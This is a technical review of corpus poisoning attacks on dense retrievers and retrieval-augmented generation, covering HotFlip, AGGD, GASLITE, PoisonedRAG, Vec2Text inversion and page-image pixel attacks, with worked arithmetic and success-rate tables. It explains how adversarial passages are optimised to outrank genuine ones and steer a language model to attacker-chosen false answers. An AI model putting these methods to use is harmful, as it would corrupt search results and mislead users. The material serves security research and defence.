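# Corpus Poisoning of Dense Retrievers, and How Document Format Changes the Risk

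## How dense retrieval works and what corpus poisoning is

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds crafted documents to the collection a system searches so that they rank highly for queries they do not answer. The attacker does not change the search model. Most published attacks target dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors (lists of numbers) and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. These models often search PDF files. A PDF page can be indexed as text or as an image, which determines whether an attacker manipulates characters or pixels.

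### One vector per document

BM25, the standard ranking formula for keyword search, scores a document by the query words that occur in it, so a document that answers the question in other words scores badly. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The passage that answers it contains "the villain Sauron" but not "bad guy". Their model, DPR, learns vectors that put the question and the passage close together.

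DPR is a dual encoder. One neural network, $E_Q$, maps the query to a vector, and a second one, $E_P$, maps each passage to a vector of the same length (768 numbers in DPR). The score is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

Training raises this number for questions and passages that belong together and lowers it for pairs that do not. Since the passage encoder doesn't need a query, the operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues did so for 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. When a query arrives, the system computes one new vector and finds the *k* passages with the highest scores, which is called top-*k* search.

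Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the query vector be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and let the collection hold three passages:

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: the actor who played Sauron | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| B: bad guys in westerns | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0 + 0 = 0.48 |
| C: how jewellers make rings | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

A top-2 search returns A and B. If someone adds a document X whose vector is (0.7, 0.5, 0.5), it scores 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86, and the search returns A and X instead. The score depends only on X's vector, so the text of X could be gibberish.

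One document can score well on many queries because its average score over a set of queries equals its inner product with the average of the query vectors. A document whose vector points towards the middle of a cluster of queries therefore scores fairly well on all of them, including those the attacker never saw.

### Many vectors per document

A single vector has to compress a whole passage or page. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, keep one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and delay the comparison until the query arrives, which gives the method its name, late interaction. Their scoring rule, MaxSim, takes each query vector, finds its best match among the document's vectors, and adds up these best matches:

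$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; E_{q_i} \cdot E_{d_j}$$

Suppose a query has two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Document A has the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Its best match for each query vector is 0.8, so its MaxSim score is 1.6. Document B has (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). Its best matches are 1.0 for the first query vector and 0.28 for the second, so it scores 1.28. To score well under MaxSim, a document needs a good match for every query vector. This also applies to an attacker's document, but the attacker can use many vectors to match the query. A document containing exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 2.0, higher than both A and B.

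The document vectors still don't depend on the query, so an operator can store them ahead of time here too. But the index is larger and search is slower.

### Three ways into the index

Before a retriever can embed a PDF, software has to turn the file into index entries. This step is called ingestion, and there are three ways to do it.

One way to ingest a file is to extract its text layer, the machine-readable text stored inside it, which may not match what the page shows. A program splits this text into chunks, and a text retriever (a dense retriever that takes documents as text) embeds each chunk. Scanned pages usually have no text layer, so ingestion starts from the page image. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the characters, layout models find titles, paragraphs and tables, and other tools rebuild the tables. The resulting text is then chunked as before.

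Products often mix these two routes. *ColPali* (2024), which introduced the model of the same name, used the off-the-shelf tool Unstructured as its baseline. Unstructured runs OCR on PDFs that lack native text. The simplest configuration discarded figures, images and tables as noise. Richer configurations also ran OCR on those elements, or had a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) describe them. The text retriever then scored each chunk separately, and each page received the score of its best chunk, so one high-scoring chunk is enough to raise a whole page in the ranking.

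The third way uses a page-image retriever, a dense retriever that embeds a picture of the page directly, without OCR or parsing. *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such retriever, Document Screenshot Embedding (DSE). DSE scales a screenshot to 1344 × 1344 pixels and cuts it into 16 sub-images. A vision encoder divides each sub-image, plus a reduced copy of the whole page, into 576 patches. Groups of four patches are then merged, which leaves (16 + 1) × 576 / 4 = 2,448 patch embeddings. A language model turns these into one vector for the page. ColPali, another page-image retriever, instead keeps a separate vector of 128 numbers for each patch and compares these vectors with the query through MaxSim.

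People adopt the third route because it retrieves relevant pages better. In *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on OCR text and on page images. They used nDCG@5, which measures how high the relevant pages rank among the first five results. Switching from text to images raised a DSE model's score from 76.9 to 85.5 out of 100. It raised the score of ColQwen2, which applies ColPali's method to a different base model, from 77.5 to 88.0.

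A text encoder accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to swap one discrete token for another, whereas pixel values vary almost continuously. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker who has the model can therefore use its gradients (the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the score) to edit the document directly. This is a good reason to suspect that page-image retrievers are more exposed, but it is not yet evidence that they are, because an attack that is easier to optimise still has to outrank every genuine page in the collection.

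### What counts as corpus poisoning

The usual definition of corpus poisoning for dense retrieval comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced the first attack of this kind that uses a retriever's gradients. The attacker adds a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial passages, designed to rank for queries they do not answer, to a far larger corpus $\mathcal{C}$. The attack succeeds on a query if at least one of these passages reaches the top *k*. Earlier attacks on search models mostly edited a passage to change its rank for one or a few queries. In corpus poisoning, the same small set has to work for a wide range of queries, most of which the attacker has not seen.

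Elsewhere in machine learning, "poisoning" usually means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker must reach the data before training, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, consider hard when the model comes ready-made from a company like Meta or Google. Corpus poisoning requires only getting documents into the collection, such as through a Wikipedia edit, a web page that a crawler picks up, or an employee's upload. Both attacks can target the same product, and *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) examines them against systems that design proteins from written requests.

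Corpus poisoning is harder to distinguish from search-engine optimisation (SEO). Ordinary SEO promotes a page for searches to which it is relevant, and its author wants visitors to read the page and stay. "Black hat" SEO exploits weaknesses in the ranking. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants their phone to rank first for "best budget smartphone", and they use the same pixel optimisation for that purpose as for general disruption. Black hat SEO and general disruption can therefore share a technique, but they differ in their goal and so in how presentable the document has to remain.

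### The attacker's position

A success rate means little without a statement of what the attacker had to work with. Four things vary between studies.

The first is access to the retriever's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker does not have them. Zou and colleagues adopt a strict version of the black-box case, in which the attacker cannot even query the retriever. White-box access is a realistic assumption for many systems because they run public models. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for instance, used by default a retriever that anyone could download. Attackers do not have the weights of a retriever behind a commercial interface, and Zhuang and colleagues say that their attacks would not apply there.

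Knowledge of queries matters at least as much. An attacker may know a few target queries, hold a log of queries from the same distribution as the future ones (in-domain), or know neither the queries nor the collection (out-of-domain). An attacker may also know only part of a query. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, gave an attacker only two random terms from each of 162 long scientific queries, on average a fifth of the usable terms. With five documents inserted per query, at least one reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four terms, the figure was 89.5%. The retriever in this test combined BM25 with an older vector method, so the numbers do not carry over to modern dense retrievers, but they suggest that there is no sharp line between knowing a query and not knowing it.

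The number of inserted documents is easy to misreport, because a share of the corpus means little without the number of documents per target. In the same study, five documents aimed at one query made up 0.10% of a collection of 5,183. When the researchers attacked all 300 queries at once with the same effort, five documents per query, the 1,500 poisoned documents made up 22.45% of the enlarged collection.

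Finally, fidelity is how closely the altered document resembles its seed document, the ordinary document from which the attack started. An attacker who only wants to ruin the search results doesn't need fidelity, but a seller does, as does any attacker who expects a filter or a human reviewer. Requiring more fidelity limits how much the document can change, which tends to lower the success rate.

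| Work | Retriever's weights | Queries | Inserted documents | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | needed | a training set; tests on unseen in-domain and out-of-domain queries | 1 to 500 in total | not required |
| Zhuang and colleagues | needed | known groups of ten; in-domain; out-of-domain | 1 to 100 in total | adjustable |
| Zou and colleagues | with and without | the exact target question | typically 5 per question | no seed document, but the text must carry meaning |
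| Sung and colleagues | not needed | full query, a few of its terms, or none | 1, 3 or 5 per query | not required |

### Measuring success

The standard measure is success@*k*, the share of queries with at least one adversarial document among the top *k* results. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) calls it attack success rate (ASR@20), and *ProGRank* (2026) calls it Poison Hit Rate.

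An adversarial document reaches the top *k* exactly when fewer than *k* other documents outscore it. Document X from the first example scores 0.86, and only passage A scores higher, so the attack fails at *k* = 1 and succeeds at *k* = 2. If the collection gains another genuine passage with a score of 0.90, the attack also fails at *k* = 2, even though X, the query and the retriever are unchanged.

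Measured success rates also rise as more results are counted. Zhuang and colleagues inserted a single optimised page image into about 1.2 million screenshots and ran unseen in-domain queries through DSE. Success@1 was 11.8%, success@5 32.4%, success@10 41.9% and success@100 70.0%. The same attack could therefore be accurately described as hitting about one query in nine or seven in ten. Which figure matters depends on the use, because a person looks at the first few results, while a system that re-ranks candidates may process a hundred.

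*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested its attack on collections of different sizes. The attack placed a poisoned passage in the top ten for 86.4% of queries among 100,000 passages and for 74.2% among 21 million. The success rate fell by only about 12 percentage points when the collection grew 210-fold, presumably because most of the added passages are irrelevant to any given query.

A poisoned document's chance of being retrieved may depend more on how closely the genuine documents match the query than on how many there are. In the protein-design study, requests written to the same template as the 712,248 stored records had very close genuine neighbours, and poisoned documents aimed at particular requests were retrieved 58% of the time. Free-text requests had less close neighbours, and the figure was 97%. Comparisons across datasets are unreliable for a similar reason. When Zhong and colleagues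 inserted 50 passages optimised on one set of questions into other collections, success@20 was 69.6% in a collection of 8,600 documents and 95.3% in one of 8.8 million, the opposite of what we would expect from size alone.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches the top *k* documents for a question and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Zou and colleagues give two conditions that an attacker must meet to get a particular false answer. The retrieval condition requires the poisoned text to be among the top *k*, and the generation condition requires the language model to give the attacker's answer when that text is its only context. A text can meet the first condition without meeting the second. A copy of the question scores very well with the retriever but supplies no answer, and the nonsense passages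 of Zhong and colleagues rank highly without steering the model to a chosen answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text, one for each condition. With five such texts per question, in a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and without access to the retriever, they obtained the target answer for 97% of the questions on one dataset. The generation condition is easier to meet in isolation than in use, where genuine documents usually sit beside the poisoned one and may contradict it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that retrieving more documents while the number of poisoned ones stays fixed may dilute the attack. The results of *SilentRetrieval* are consistent with this. As its collection grew, success on the generated answer fell by 18.3 points and success on retrieval by 12.2 points, so some poisoned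 documents still reached the language model but no longer changed what it wrote.

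## Text attacks that use the retriever's gradients

An attacker who has a text retriever's weights can calculate how each token in a passage affects the passage's score, and use this to build a passage that ranks highly for thousands of questions it does not answer. Later researchers have mostly improved Zhong and colleagues' search procedure or tried it on other retrievers.

### The objective

The attacker starts with a set of training queries $\mathcal{Q}$ and looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average score over them:

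$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a')$$

Since the average score is the inner product with the mean query vector, the attacker needs a text whose vector points in the direction of that mean. Because the formula doesn't include the genuine passages, the attacker doesn't need to read the collection, but also can't be sure in advance that the text will score high enough to outrank them.

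The hard part of these attacks is searching for a passage that works. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, put the number of possible 30-token passages at about $10^{135}$ for a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. The attacker also can't simply follow the gradient, because tokens can only be swapped whole. Zhong and colleagues get around this with HotFlip, which uses the gradient to guess which token replacements are worth trying. Ebrahimi and colleagues published the method in 2018 for fooling text classifiers.

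### Replacing one token

Before an encoder does anything else, it looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. (This is separate from the single vector that the encoder eventually produces for the whole passage.) Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token now at some position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the average score with respect to that embedding. If we pretend that the score is a linear function of the embedding, swapping token $t$ for token $t'$ changes the score by about

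$$(e_{t'} - e_t)^\top g$$

The term $e_t^\top g$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates only requires $e_{t'}^\top g$. Multiplying the embedding table by the gradient once gives this value for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the passage has an average score of 0.70. The gradient at the chosen position is (0.2, −0.1) and the current token's embedding is (0.3, 0.2), so their dot product is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04.

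| Candidate | Embedding | Inner product with gradient | Predicted change | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15 | +0.11 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| B | (0.5, −0.8) | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | +0.14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.6) | −0.08 − 0.06 = −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.52 | not computed |

With a shortlist of two, the attack drops C, runs the passage through the encoder once with A and once with B, and keeps A because its true score is higher, even though B ranked higher by gradient. The gradient ranking can be wrong because the gradient is the slope at the current embedding, and a replacement jumps to a different point, where the slope may be different. Su and colleagues found that the top-ranked replacement was actually the best one only 9% of the time, but the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. The attack therefore uses the gradient only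 to draw up a shortlist.

The full procedure of Zhong and colleagues starts from a random passage in the collection. At each step it

1. draws a batch of 64 training queries and picks one token position at random,
2. uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens for that position,
3. computes the true average score with each of the 100, and
4. makes the best replacement.

Each passage was 50 tokens long and took 5,000 steps to make, which meant scoring about 500,000 trial passages. The starting text makes little difference. Starting from 50 blank placeholder tokens instead of a real passage lowered success@20 for ten passages against one retriever from 98.1% to 95.8%.

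### Several passages

A single vector can't be close to every question people ask, so the attacker makes several passages. The attacker first sorts the training queries into *k* groups with *k*-means, an algorithm that puts each query vector in the group whose mean is nearest, and then runs the attack separately on each group. The resulting passages are gibberish with a recognisable theme. One that Zhong and colleagues optimised for basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "russell" among dozens of unrelated words.

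Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) show in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that finding the best set of passages for a given budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They compared several ways of dividing the queries and found that *k*-means worked best for a given budget, except in some cases with very few passages, where a greedy method did slightly better.

### Results on five retrievers

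Zhong and colleagues optimised passages on the training queries of two datasets and tested them on queries held back from the attack. Natural Questions (NQ) has 3,452 test questions and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. MS MARCO has 6,980 test queries and 8.8 million passages from the web. The five retrievers were

- Contriever, which its developers pre-trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages,
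- Contriever-ms, the same model after further training on labelled MS MARCO data,
- DPR-nq and DPR-mul, versions of DPR trained on NQ alone and on several datasets, and
- ANCE, another retriever trained on labelled pairs.

Two years later, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives success@20 on NQ, in percent, from both studies. The rerun figures for 1 and 10 passages are averages over five runs, and those for 50 passages come from a single run.

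| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 10 passages, original | 10 passages, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

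Zhong and colleagues added one adversarial passage to a collection of 2.7 million. It ranked in the top 20 for 84.2% of questions with Contriever but had no effect on DPR. With 500 such passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the NQ test questions for each of the five retrievers.

The two studies disagree about Contriever-ms. Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typo, and had no reply from the original team when they published. But a single typo can't explain the whole disagreement, because the other Contriever-ms figures differ too. The gap is even larger on MS MARCO, where 50 passages reached 34.9% in the original and 95.3% in the rerun. In the original results, training on labelled data appears to almost eliminate Contriever's weakness to a single passage. In the rerun, it helps somewhat, but attacks with 50 passages still succeed on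 nearly every question. Training on labelled pairs is not the only thing that protects DPR.

Part of the explanation is probably vector length. An inner product grows with the length of the passage's vector as well as with how well its direction matches the query:

$$E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a) = \|E_Q(q)\| \, \|E_P(a)\| \cos\theta$$

A passage with a very long vector can therefore outrank well-matched passages even if its vector points only roughly towards the query. Li and colleagues measured vector lengths on ArguAna, a small collection of arguments. Adversarial passages against Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. At those lengths, an adversarial passage needs a cosine of only about 0.2 with the query to outrank a normal passage whose vector points in exactly the same direction as the query. Against Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted the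 attack much better, the averages were 70.87 for adversarial passages and 65.65 for normal ones, so the attack gained almost nothing from vector length.

Many retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine models and found that those scoring by inner product were more vulnerable than those scoring by cosine. They also found Contriever unusually easy to attack and warn that it is unrepresentative, though researchers often test attacks on it. But DPR and ANCE also score by inner product here, so vector length doesn't explain all the differences in vulnerability.

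An attacker who wants readers to see a particular message has to keep it in the passage. Zhong and colleagues opened the passage with a fixed false claim about the government and chemtrails and optimised only the tokens after it. With this constraint, success@20 against Contriever dropped from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

### Queries from other domains

In the original study, the adversarial passages worked surprisingly well on unrelated subjects. Zhong and colleagues generated 50 passages by attacking Contriever with NQ queries, then inserted them into other collections. Success@20 was 94.1% for financial questions (FiQA), 97.2% for questions from the forum Quora, 90.0% for biomedical queries about COVID-19 and 76.1% for finding related scientific papers (SCIDOCS).

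To check whether the passages worked simply because some NQ questions resemble the new ones, the researchers assigned each test query to its nearest group of training queries and inserted only the passage made for that group. On HotpotQA, which also consists of questions about Wikipedia, success stayed at 97.9%. On SCIDOCS it fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so most of the full set's successes there came from passages made for other groups. This fits the idea that these passages have long vectors that score well in many directions.

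If so, retrievers that are less prone to long vectors should be less exposed to out-of-domain attacks, and some evidence supports this. Su and colleagues optimised a single 30-token passage with HotFlip on NQ and inserted it into a sample of 10,000 FiQA passages. Success@20 was 69.7% for Contriever, 4.1% for ANCE, 3.1% for Contriever-ms and below 1% for both versions of DPR. But the target domain also matters, since the same experiment on Quora gave 72.4% for ANCE and 7.2% for DPR-nq. The 94.1% on financial questions is therefore a result for Contriever and not a measure of the general risk.

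### Late interaction and keyword search

Zhong and colleagues also attacked ColBERT, a late-interaction retriever. With 50 passages of 50 tokens each, success@20 on NQ was 11.5%. Lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised it to 20.1%. A single passage achieved 0.1% at either length.

The researchers attribute this to MaxSim being less sensitive to a change in a single token. In a single-vector retriever, each replacement can shift the vector for the entire passage, whereas in ColBERT it mostly helps the query tokens for which the new token becomes the best match, so the attacker needs many tokens to cover many queries. Results for Contriever-ms, a single-vector retriever, support this. Success with 50 passages was 63.5% at 10 tokens, 81.6% at 20, 80.9% at 50 and 79.2% at 100, so using more than 20 tokens didn't help. However, Su and colleagues found that longer passages generally help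 against single-vector retrievers if the search runs until it stops improving. ColBERT's 11.5% is lower than the figure for most of the single-vector models in the original study, but no lower than DPR-nq's in the rerun, so these results don't show that late interaction is safer in general.

The attack failed against BM25. BM25 has no gradients, so Zhong and colleagues maximised its score directly for each group of queries. The best passages were one word repeated, such as "what" 50 times, and inserting 50 of these passages succeeded on none of the queries. The passages optimised against Contriever also had a 0% success rate when BM25 was the retriever. To rank highly for many queries under BM25, a short text would have to contain the distinctive words of thousands of different questions. An attacker who knows some of the words in a particular query has a much better chance, as Sung and colleagues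 showed in experiments with two and four known terms.

### Better searches

HotFlip wastes computation because it tests replacements at one random position at a time. If none of the candidates there improves the score, the passage doesn't change, and the next step may pick the same position and test the same candidates again. The passage can also reach a point where no shortlisted replacement helps at any position, and then HotFlip keeps retesting the same candidates without changing anything.

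Su and colleagues replaced HotFlip's search with Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD). Suppose the attacker can test 150 candidate replacements per step for a passage of 30 tokens. HotFlip tests the 150 most promising replacements for one position. AGGD tests the 5 most promising for each of the 30 positions and makes the best replacement overall. If none of them helps, the next step tests the candidates ranked 6th to 10th at each position, and so on until one does. On Contriever, AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate found by any method more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

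The figures are success@20 percentages for one adversarial passage and NQ queries. The third method picks candidates at random rather than by gradient.

| Retriever | AGGD | HotFlip | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 92.5 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 63.5 | 58.4 | 32.5 |
| ANCE | 80.9 | 65.7 | 31.0 |
| DPR-mul | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DPR-nq | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The gain is large only for ANCE. For the other retrievers, it is about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. I think the last column is more informative. Against Contriever, blind trial and error came within about 12 points of the best gradient method, so a high success rate on Contriever is weak evidence of how good an attack is.

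These figures are not comparable with the earlier table because Su and colleagues searched only 10,000 sampled passages. With ANCE, one HotFlip passage reached the top 20 for 65.7% of queries against that sample and 1.0% of queries against the full NQ collection, which is 268 times larger. The attacks also differed in passage length and number of steps, but the difference in the number of genuine passages competing for the top 20 is the most likely reason for such a wide gap.

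Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that researchers who test retrievers only with HotFlip underestimate the danger. Their own attack, GASLITE, also follows the gradient but changes several positions per step. It keeps the attacker's message as a fixed opening and optimises a string of tokens after it. They tried it with three levels of knowledge about the queries:

- When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE consistently took first place.
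- When the attacker knew only the topic, such as Harry Potter, and had some sample queries, a handful of passages reached the top results for most unseen queries on that topic. In one demonstration, a single passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of them.
- When the queries could be about anything, the attack still worked but needed a relatively large number of passages.

Zhong and colleagues studied the last case, so their low figures for DPR don't mean that DPR would resist an attacker with a narrower aim. Ben-Tov and Sharif also point out that the original attack assumes control over the tokens that enter the model, whereas a real attacker controls only text. A sequence of tokens written out as text may split into different tokens when the retriever tokenizes it.

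### Faster attacks, and attacks without queries

The original code took Li and colleagues about four hours on one graphics processor for each 50-token passage, so 500 passages would take 83 days. They cut this to 15 minutes per passage, or about five days for 500, by averaging the query vectors before the search instead of computing a gradient for every query. The two calculations should give the same answer because the score is an inner product. The faster version did about as well overall and better on ANCE, with 43.4% against 34.5% for 50 passages on NQ. Its results for a single passage varied much more between runs. Averaging the vectors shouldn't cause this, so the cause is probably somewhere else in the code.

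They also ran the search for up to 20,000 steps against Contriever-ms and found that success generally kept rising, especially for a single passage. The usual limit of 5,000 steps is therefore a choice about computing time, and the attack can still improve beyond it.

All of these attacks require sample queries, which an outsider may not have. Li and colleagues therefore used the collection instead, grouping its passages with *k*-means and optimising each adversarial passage towards the mean of one group. On ArguAna and FiQA, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection (about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA) gave a success@20 above 80% against both Contriever and Contriever-ms. The same method had very little effect on DPR-nq, DPR-mul and Dragon+, even at 0.5%, though HotFlip still worked against Dragon+ when the attacker had training queries.

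### Retrievers built from large language models

The retrievers discussed so far use BERT-style encoders, based on a 2018 language model. Contriever has only 110 million parameters, while many of the best current retrievers adapt large language models with billions. In April 2026, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reported HotFlip attacks on six of these larger retrievers, using the faster code and 50-token documents. The table gives success@20 as a percentage, averaged over five runs with 50 adversarial documents per collection.

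| Retriever | Parameters | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms (BERT-style) | 110 million | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 (BERT-style) | 561 million | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
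| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |

Comparing the newer models with Contriever-ms exaggerates the progress, because Contriever-ms is the only model in the table that scores by inner product and so the only one that an attacker can exploit with long vectors. BGE-M3 is the fairer comparison because it uses cosine similarity, like the six newer models. Most of the newer models resist the attack better than BGE-M3, but DIVER is about level with it on NQ, and both DIVER and ReasonEmbed do worse on MS MARCO. The attack success rate against DPR-nq, a much older and smaller model, was only 7.0% on NQ in the 2025 rerun, lower than for three of the six newer models, so building a retriever on a large language model does not guarantee better resistance.

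Within one model family, larger retrievers do seem harder to poison. On HotpotQA, attack success fell from 25.1% for the Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion, although on NQ the middle size resisted slightly better than the largest. The spread of the document vectors may matter too. On MS MARCO, models whose document vectors point in more similar directions were easier to poison, with a correlation of 0.91. That result comes from seven models and one dataset, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar relationship in their own models.

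GTE's row of zeros is the hardest result to interpret. Its developers have not published its training details, and the researchers could not identify what makes it different. GTE may be hard to poison in general, or HotFlip's gradient estimates may work badly on it, in which case a different search could succeed. The white-box results, which the study describes as an upper bound on what an attacker can do, are an upper bound only for attackers who use this version of HotFlip with 50 tokens and this number of documents.

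In every test, these passages have failed against models other than the one they were optimised for. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% even between Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no successes between different model families. Li and colleagues got 0.0% for most pairs of seven retrievers. In the 2026 study, every pair of different models stayed below 1%, including those where Contriever-ms was the target. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system runs therefore gains almost nothing by optimising against another one. The 2026 study did not test attackers who train a copy of the target model on its observed behaviour and then compute gradients on the copy, and it names this as an open threat.

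## Text attacks without model weights, and attacks in fluent text

An attacker can't compute gradients for a retriever whose weights are private. Companies such as OpenAI and Voyage AI sell access to their retrievers only through an API, which takes in a text and returns its vector. HotFlip passages optimised against a public model almost never work on a different retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE passages transferred better, but mainly between models of the same family. They transferred well when the attacker knew the topic of the queries and poorly when the queries could be about anything.

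Gradient attacks also produce gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity. A language model reads the text and gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A text would have a perplexity of 50 if every token had a probability of 1/50. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li and Lupart (2025) measured average perplexities between about 6,000 and 59,000 for HotFlip documents on six datasets.

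The newer attacks each avoid some of these problems. Attacking one known question is much easier than attacking thousands of unseen ones, so success rates are comparable only between attacks with the same kind of target.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries targeted by each document | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding inversion | the target retriever's API, sample queries | many | resembles a garbled question |
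| Continuous-space attack | the retriever's weights, an existing document | those that the existing document ranks for | nonsense, but less improbable than HotFlip's |
| Question plus false answer | the question | one | fluent |
| Optimised prefix | the target retriever's API, the question | one | about ten arbitrary tokens, then ordinary text |
| Trained generator | the question, public models to train with | one | fluent but repetitive |

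### Decoding an average query

Morris and colleagues developed Vec2Text in 2023 to show that embeddings can leak private text. Given only a vector, it tries to write the text that produced it. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The attacker sends many texts to the retriever's API and collects their embeddings.
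2. With these pairs, the attacker trains one language model to guess a text from its embedding.
3. The attacker trains a second model to correct the guess. Its inputs are the target embedding, the current guess and the guess's own embedding.
4. To decode a new vector, the attacker runs the second model repeatedly, embeds several candidate corrections each time, and keeps those closest to the target.

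To poison a corpus, the attacker groups sample queries with *k*-means, as in the HotFlip attack of Zhong and colleagues, and then decodes each group's average embedding into a passage. Each passage still targets many queries, but the attacker no longer needs gradients. One decoded passage reads "when does the 7 episode season of the new two come out".

Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on the GTR-base retriever with unseen NQ questions. They also inserted the average query vectors directly into the index, without any text, to see how well a perfect decoder would do. The table gives success rates in percent.

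| Method | Passages | Success@10 | Success@20 | Success@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Vec2Text | 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Average query vectors | 10 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 57.5 |
| Vec2Text | 100 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 18.9 |
| Average query vectors | 100 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 86.8 |
| Vec2Text | 1,000 | 26.8 | 33.5 | 52.1 |
| Average query vectors | 1,000 | 77.9 | 87.3 | 98.0 |

With ten passages, neither text attack achieves much. Vec2Text becomes a threat only when the attacker inserts hundreds of passages, although even 1,000 is less than 0.04% of the NQ collection. The decoded texts fall far short of the average vectors, probably because Vec2Text is trained on the embeddings of real passages, and an average of many questions may not be close to the embedding of any real text. Zhuang and colleagues call the average vectors an upper bound, but an average vector only has the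 highest mean similarity to its group of questions. Some other vector might reach the top ten for more of them.

Vec2Text is also faster than HotFlip. It decoded a passage in five seconds on one H100 graphics processor, compared with about two hours for HotFlip. But the attacker first has to train Vec2Text for the target retriever, which took about five days. Li and colleagues' faster HotFlip code would take about ten days to produce 1,000 passages, so an attacker who has the weights saves less time with Vec2Text than the original comparison suggests.

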